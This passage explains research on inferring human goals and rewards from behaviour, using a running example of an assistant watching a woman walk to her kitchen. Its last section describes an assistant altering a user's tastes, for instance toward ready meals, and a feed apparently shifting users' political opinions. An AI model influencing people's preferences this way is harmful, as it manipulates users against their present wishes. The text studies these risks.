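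Spizzirri accepts that a fixed description is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed approach must fail. He thinks the danger begins when a description stops changing in response to the people it describes. His alternative is an agent whose values keep developing as it interacts with people, but he leaves its design and testing to later papers. Such an agent would still need assumptions to determine which human actions should change its values.

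### People manage it every day

People cope with the same ambiguity all the time. A friend who sees the dieter hesitate at the fridge doesn't consider that she might be a perverse planner. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. It is also good evidence that the problem has workable solutions. For example, the helpers in Minecraft worked well enough with a human model based on recordings of real players.

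The reply is strongest for short, familiar tasks, where people want similar things, make similar mistakes and can ask or object when someone misreads them. Evans and colleagues relied on human judgements for this reason, but listed a better standard as a priority for future work. Understanding each other in such tasks doesn't show that people can identify each other's deeper values. For example, two friends may agree that the dieter is reaching for the cake but disagree about whether she would be better off without it.

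An assistant could use these shared assumptions and do about as well as a considerate friend. But the dieter can usually correct a friend's misreading before it does much harm. An assistant that orders food for thousands of households could act on the same misreading in all of them before anyone noticed.

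## What happens when inferred goals are carried into new situations

Every morning a woman walks down a corridor to her kitchen. An assistant that has watched her for a year might conclude that she wants to get to the kitchen, or that she likes the corridor, where her photographs hang. The corridor is the only way to the kitchen, so both explanations predict the same walk, and watching her for another year won't show which is right. Then a builder puts in a door between her bedroom and the kitchen. She will use the door if she wants to get to the kitchen, but she will keep taking the corridor if she wants to see the photographs. To decide which route to keep clear of boxes, the assistant now needs to know which goal she has.

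In an *open-ended environment*, such as most homes, new options, people and aims keep appearing. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem concerned an observer that doesn't know how a person turns her wishes into actions. The woman's assistant can know this exactly and still make the wrong prediction about the door.

### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell described one source of the ambiguity in 1999. *Potential shaping* gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

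R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. They proved that this leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, whatever the potentials are. Whatever she gains on entering a state, she pays back on leaving it. Over a whole path only the potential of the starting point remains, and it is the same for every path she could take from there.

Suppose that in the house, γ = 0.9, reaching the kitchen is worth 10, and the potential is 10 in the corridor and 0 in every other room.

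| Move | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom to corridor | 0 | 9 |
| Corridor to kitchen | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting in the corridor | 0 | −1 |
| Corridor back to bedroom | 0 | −10 |

The original reward function describes someone who wants to reach the kitchen, while the shaped one seems to describe someone who likes going into the corridor. The walk from bedroom to kitchen has a discounted value of 9 under both. The shaped function penalises her for lingering or turning back, so she can't collect the 9 repeatedly.

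Shaping does no harm when the new door opens if the assistant applies the same formula to the new move. Going straight from bedroom to kitchen is then worth 10 under both functions, so she should use the door. But that move was impossible before, so her past behaviour doesn't constrain its reward. An assistant that has learned that entering the corridor is worth 9 and entering the kitchen is worth 0 may well give the new door a value of 0 and predict that she will ignore it.

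*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for many kinds of data, which changes to the reward function cannot be detected even with unlimited data. A perfect planner's behavior shows only which actions are best. When a person is Boltzmann-rational, the frequency of her mistakes also shows how much worse the other actions are for her. The only changes that cannot be detected from her complete policy are therefore potential shaping and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

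For example, suppose the old kitchen door sticks half the time. Getting in might be worth 10 to her and finding the door stuck 0, so trying it is worth 5 on average. But getting in might instead be worth −10 and finding it stuck 20, since the average is still 5 and she would try the door just as often. Once a carpenter has repaired the door, trying it is worth 10 under the first reward function and −10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose results have new probabilities, the inferred reward could have any value. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. If rewards depend only on where she is and what she does, this ambiguity disappears, but the assistant has to know that her rewards are like that.

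If nothing changes, an assistant can compare a person's plans without knowing her actual rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that when people follow a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of each action's probability already works as a reward function. If the woman goes into the corridor on 90% of mornings and goes back to bed on the rest, the two actions have rewards of −0.1 and −2.3. These numbers only record her habits and contain nothing about kitchens or photographs, but they give the right difference in value between any two plans as long as the house and her discount stay the same. To evaluate plans for an altered house, the assistant needs her actual rewards, and inferring them takes an extra assumption, such as that doing nothing is worth 0.

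More varied data also help. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and they suggest combining data from several environments. The assistant would learn more from one morning with the new door open than from another year without it.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

All of this assumed that the assistant's model of the human was exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studied an observer that sees a person's complete policy and infers a reward function to explain it, but uses a slightly wrong model of how the person plans. The paper measured the error as a distance between the inferred and true reward functions, based on how each ranks all possible policies. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite,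 and about 0.5 means they are almost unrelated.

They proved that if the observer's discount is even slightly wrong, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. For example, suppose the assistant assumes a discount of 0.91 but the woman's is really 0.90. The assistant treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s). At her true discount, only a difference of 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would have no effect, so an extra reward of 0.01Φ(s′) remains. If the corridor has a potential of 10,000, this adds 100 to every visit, ten times the kitchen's reward. An assistant that used this reward function to plan for her would try to keep her in the corridor all day.

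Errors of this size are likely, since estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Errors about transitions have the same effect. If the assistant thinks the old door sticks 50% of the time but it actually sticks 49% of the time, a huge reward for one result and a huge penalty for the other don't fully cancel, and they leave a similar remainder.

A wrong β, by contrast, does not change the ranking. Skalse and Abate showed in an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that an error in β only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. β mattered a great deal in the two-café example because the observer had seen only a few steps and had to decide how confident to be.

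Even with every parameter right, small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose she values being in the kitchen 0.01 more than being in the bedroom. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she will choose the kitchen 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if she values it 0.01 less. An observer that underestimates how often she chooses the kitchen by half a percentage point will therefore infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model has this problem if small changes in reward always produce small changes in behaviour. In this example, though, she barely cares which room she is in, so the mistake does her almost no harm.

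These are worst-case results, so they don't show that inference usually fails. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the method works for nearly all the others. Few people have a reward function that assigns a corridor a potential of 10,000, and an assistant with a sensible prior would give that hypothesis very little weight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could restore some guarantees, as long as the true one is still among them. The reliability of inference therefore depends on the prior, which the assistant can't learn from the woman's behaviour.

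### Typical errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too began with a bad case, showing that for any set of recorded actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose rewards are far from the inferred ones. However, this person has to depart from the observer's assumptions at precisely the recorded actions, which would be an unlikely coincidence in a real person.

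They then looked for a condition that rules out such constructions. Roughly, an action that loses favour as a reward rises must not come back into favour as the reward rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The technical name is *strong log-concavity*, and under it

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence from the assumed behaviour

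The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the rewards. The divergence compares the person's action probabilities with the model's in the states she visits. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08. Improving the human model enough to halve the divergence also halves this limit.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and with recordings of real people. Small departures from the assumed model produced only small errors in the inferred rewards. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, so the condition can't be assumed to hold.

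Two features of their analysis limit what it guarantees about the new door. It assumes that the data identify a single reward function, so it doesn't address the ambiguity between the kitchen and the photographs. It also measures errors in the rewards, not the result of acting on them. Hong and colleagues explain that they couldn't bound the loss without knowing the new environment, because some environments magnify tiny errors.

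The standard human model may also be far from right from the start. *Human irrationality* reports simulations in which an observer assumed that people with various biases were Boltzmann-rational. The observer's inferences were much less accurate under this assumption than when it knew about the biases. For example, when a short-sighted walker missed a better reward further off, the observer overrated the nearby one. An assistant that made this mistake would choose the worse reward for the walker when both were within easy reach.

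An observer can also learn without assuming an exact model of human behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much reward each person loses compared with the best possible policy. Their method keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits, so observing more people can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The method can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody it observes comes close to that policy, provided that each seriously wrong reward function is ruled out by at least one person's behaviour.

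This guarantee requires the stated limits to be correct, because a limit that is too strict may exclude the true rewards. A reward function that assigns everything the same value also fits everyone's behaviour, so the method needs another rule for choosing within the set. Kim and colleagues also keep the environment fixed throughout, so watching more people walk down the same corridor would still not tell the assistant about the door.

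### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even if the assistant knew for certain that she wanted to reach the kitchen, it could wrongly expect her to use the new door when she thinks that door leads to the garden. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can predict when it knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs.

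The first main assumption is that the AI system acts as if guided by a world model of causes and effects, and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The second is that the model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the results, including the utility of each result.

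In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1, and 40% of patients are at level 1. All level 1 patients recover with treatment B, but only half recover with treatment A. Doctors now want to use the system for patients taking a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

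Nothing changes for the 40% who were at level 1 anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at level 1, and they may not respond like the first group, since hidden factors such as general fitness could affect both blood pressure and recovery. The system's world model might therefore predict recovery for all of them or for none.

| Treatment | Recoveries already seen at level 1 | Lowest recovery rate the system might expect | Highest |
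|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 of all patients | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 of all patients | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Under the system's world model, B's advantage over A could be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the observations. The expected recovery rates are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A in one model, and 0.4 for B and 0.8 for A in the other.

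In general, the observer can rule out treatment A only if B wins when every unknown patient counts against it. If z stands for level 1, the condition is

P_B(recovers, z) − P_A(recovers, z) − (1 − P(z)) > 0

If the recovery rates at level 1 stay the same but a share q of patients are at that level, the left side is q − 0.5q − (1 − q) = 1.5q − 1, which is positive when q is above two-thirds. The observer can predict the system's choice if most patients were already in the "new" situation.

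Bellot and colleagues also calculated how the limits change when the observer knows less. In the table, a number above 0 would mean the system must prefer that treatment, and −1 means the observer has learned nothing.

| What the observer knows | B's advantage is at least | A's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The drug puts everyone at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the system's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
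| The same, but the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good results | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Only that 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Only that blood pressure will change somehow | −1 | −1 |

The last row is a theorem that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the nature of the change is completely unknown. Open-ended environments often produce such changes.

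Observing the system in several environments, such as a hospital where some patients already take the second drug, narrows the limits. Causal knowledge also narrows them. If the observer knows that a recorded factor, such as age, accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery, the range between them becomes strictly smaller.

When the change is known precisely, as with the second drug, no algorithm can improve on these limits using the same data. People are harder to predict than these limits suggest, because they don't always maximise expected utility and their beliefs can be wrong even about familiar places. But an observer can learn from more than behaviour; the assistant, for example, can ask the woman where she thinks the door leads. For AI systems, Bellot and colleagues take their results as a reason to study and design the world models inside them.

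### When the real goal is not on the list

Some weeks later she begins stopping halfway down the corridor, at a cupboard where she keeps food for a neighbour's cat. The assistant's only candidate goals are still the kitchen and the photographs. Suppose a stop has probability 0.01 if she wants the kitchen and 0.03 if she wants to see the photographs, with equal priors. The posterior probability that she wants to see the photographs is then 0.75 after one stop and 0.90 after two. The assistant assigns a high probability to a wrong explanation because the only alternative predicts the stops even less well.

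A simple precaution is to reserve some probability for "something else". If this hypothesis starts at 0.05 and gives each of five possible actions a probability of 0.2, its probability rises to 0.34 after one stop and 0.81 after two. The assistant then has evidence that its list is incomplete and can ask her, or at least avoid doing anything drastic. It still can't infer that it should buy cat food, because "something else" doesn't specify a goal.

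For that, the assistant has to come up with new goals as the evidence arrives. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a program that does this, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They returned to the game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, but with hundreds of possible words. Considering them all at every step takes a lot of computation, so the program works in two stages:

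1. It looks at what the player has already put together and proposes words in which those letters often occur together.
2. It uses inverse planning to discard proposals that would make the player's moves irrational.

The letters "ower", for instance, might suggest "tower" and "power". If the player had walked past an available T, "tower" would lose most of its probability.

The program was about as accurate as exact inference over the whole list and used far less computation. It also predicted people's guesses better, including their mistakes when the first letters were misleading. This is good evidence that people generate possible goals from what they see and then check them. In the corridor, a tin in the woman's hand could suggest feeding an animal, a goal nobody had listed in advance.

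The remedy works only if the true goal is among the proposals. A program that proposes what usually goes together will be slow to propose an unusual goal, and it may stop searching once it finds a passable explanation. Inferring goals is also easier in the word game than in a house, because every goal in the game is a word.

### When the person is still learning

So far the woman has known what she wants. Someone who has just joined a film service may not know yet whether she likes thrillers, so her early choices are partly experiments. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use this example to ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning them herself. The observer sees which films she chooses but not how much she enjoys them.

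The analysis covers two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The second follows the Boltzmann rule using her current estimates of each option's value, which approach the true values.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
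| The choice probabilities her true rewards imply | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed, with conditions |

The guarantee in the first row comes from simply assuming that she likes her most recent choice best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and her own mistakes add up to a loss of at most 10 over a hundred films, an observer that always recommends her previous choice loses at most 11.

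"Impossible" means that for any method there is some learner for whom the errors never fade. The proof uses someone who always chooses the same film. Her choices don't show whether she likes only that film or likes all films equally and has never had a reason to switch. As in the corridor example, this ambiguity matters because an observer that has identified only her favourite has no basis for suggesting another film if the service drops it.

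A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she sometimes chooses the other films. The observer estimates her tastes from how often she chooses each genre, as if she had known those tastes all along. If she has chosen 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and β = 1, the observer infers that a thriller is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than a comedy, and a comedy ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than a documentary. Her early experiments distort these estimates, but the distortion shrinks as she watches more films.

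For this to work, the observer must know β, and she must have tried every option at least once. The sum of her own errors must grow more slowly than the number of films. The guarantee also weakens if she rarely chooses some option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the rest of the Boltzmann column open, although an observer whose estimates are all within 0.1 of the truth will never pick an option more than 0.2 worse than the best. It is still unknown whether a guarantee can hold without weakening for rarely chosen options.

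These results require her true tastes to stay fixed while she discovers them. The authors also acknowledge that people don't follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and they leave modeling more realistic learners to later work.

### When the assistant changes what she wants

Tastes can also change, sometimes because of the system trying to learn them. The woman who walks to her kitchen likes cooking, but if her assistant ordered ready meals for a few months, she might come to prefer them. The table gives invented ratings for her dinners under the two plans.

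| Whose judgement counts | She goes on cooking | The assistant switches her to ready meals |
|---|---|---|
| Her present tastes | 8 | 3 |
| The tastes she will have by then | 8 | 9 |

An assistant that tries to satisfy whatever tastes she has at the time will switch her to ready meals, because changing her tastes scores 9 and serving her present ones scores 8. An assistant that goes by her present tastes won't change them. But the same numbers could describe somebody who dislikes vegetables now and would be glad to have learned to like them, and the second assistant would never help her do it. If a change has to be an improvement by both her present and her later tastes, the assistant changes nothing in either case.

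*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual planning framework so that a person's reward function can change over time and the system's actions can affect how it changes. In this setting, methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. The paper compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no straightforward solution.

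No formula can show from the ratings alone whether ready meals and vegetables are different cases. Most people would want to know how the change happened, and whether she knew about it and agreed to it. An assistant could ask her before it starts, while she still has her present tastes, though she may find it hard to judge a taste she doesn't have yet.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans helps somewhat. An assistant that plans only as far as tonight's dinner has no reason to spend months changing her tastes, because the benefit would come too late to count. It can still change them by accident. X's feed mostly predicts immediate reactions, yet it seems to have changed its users' political opinions.
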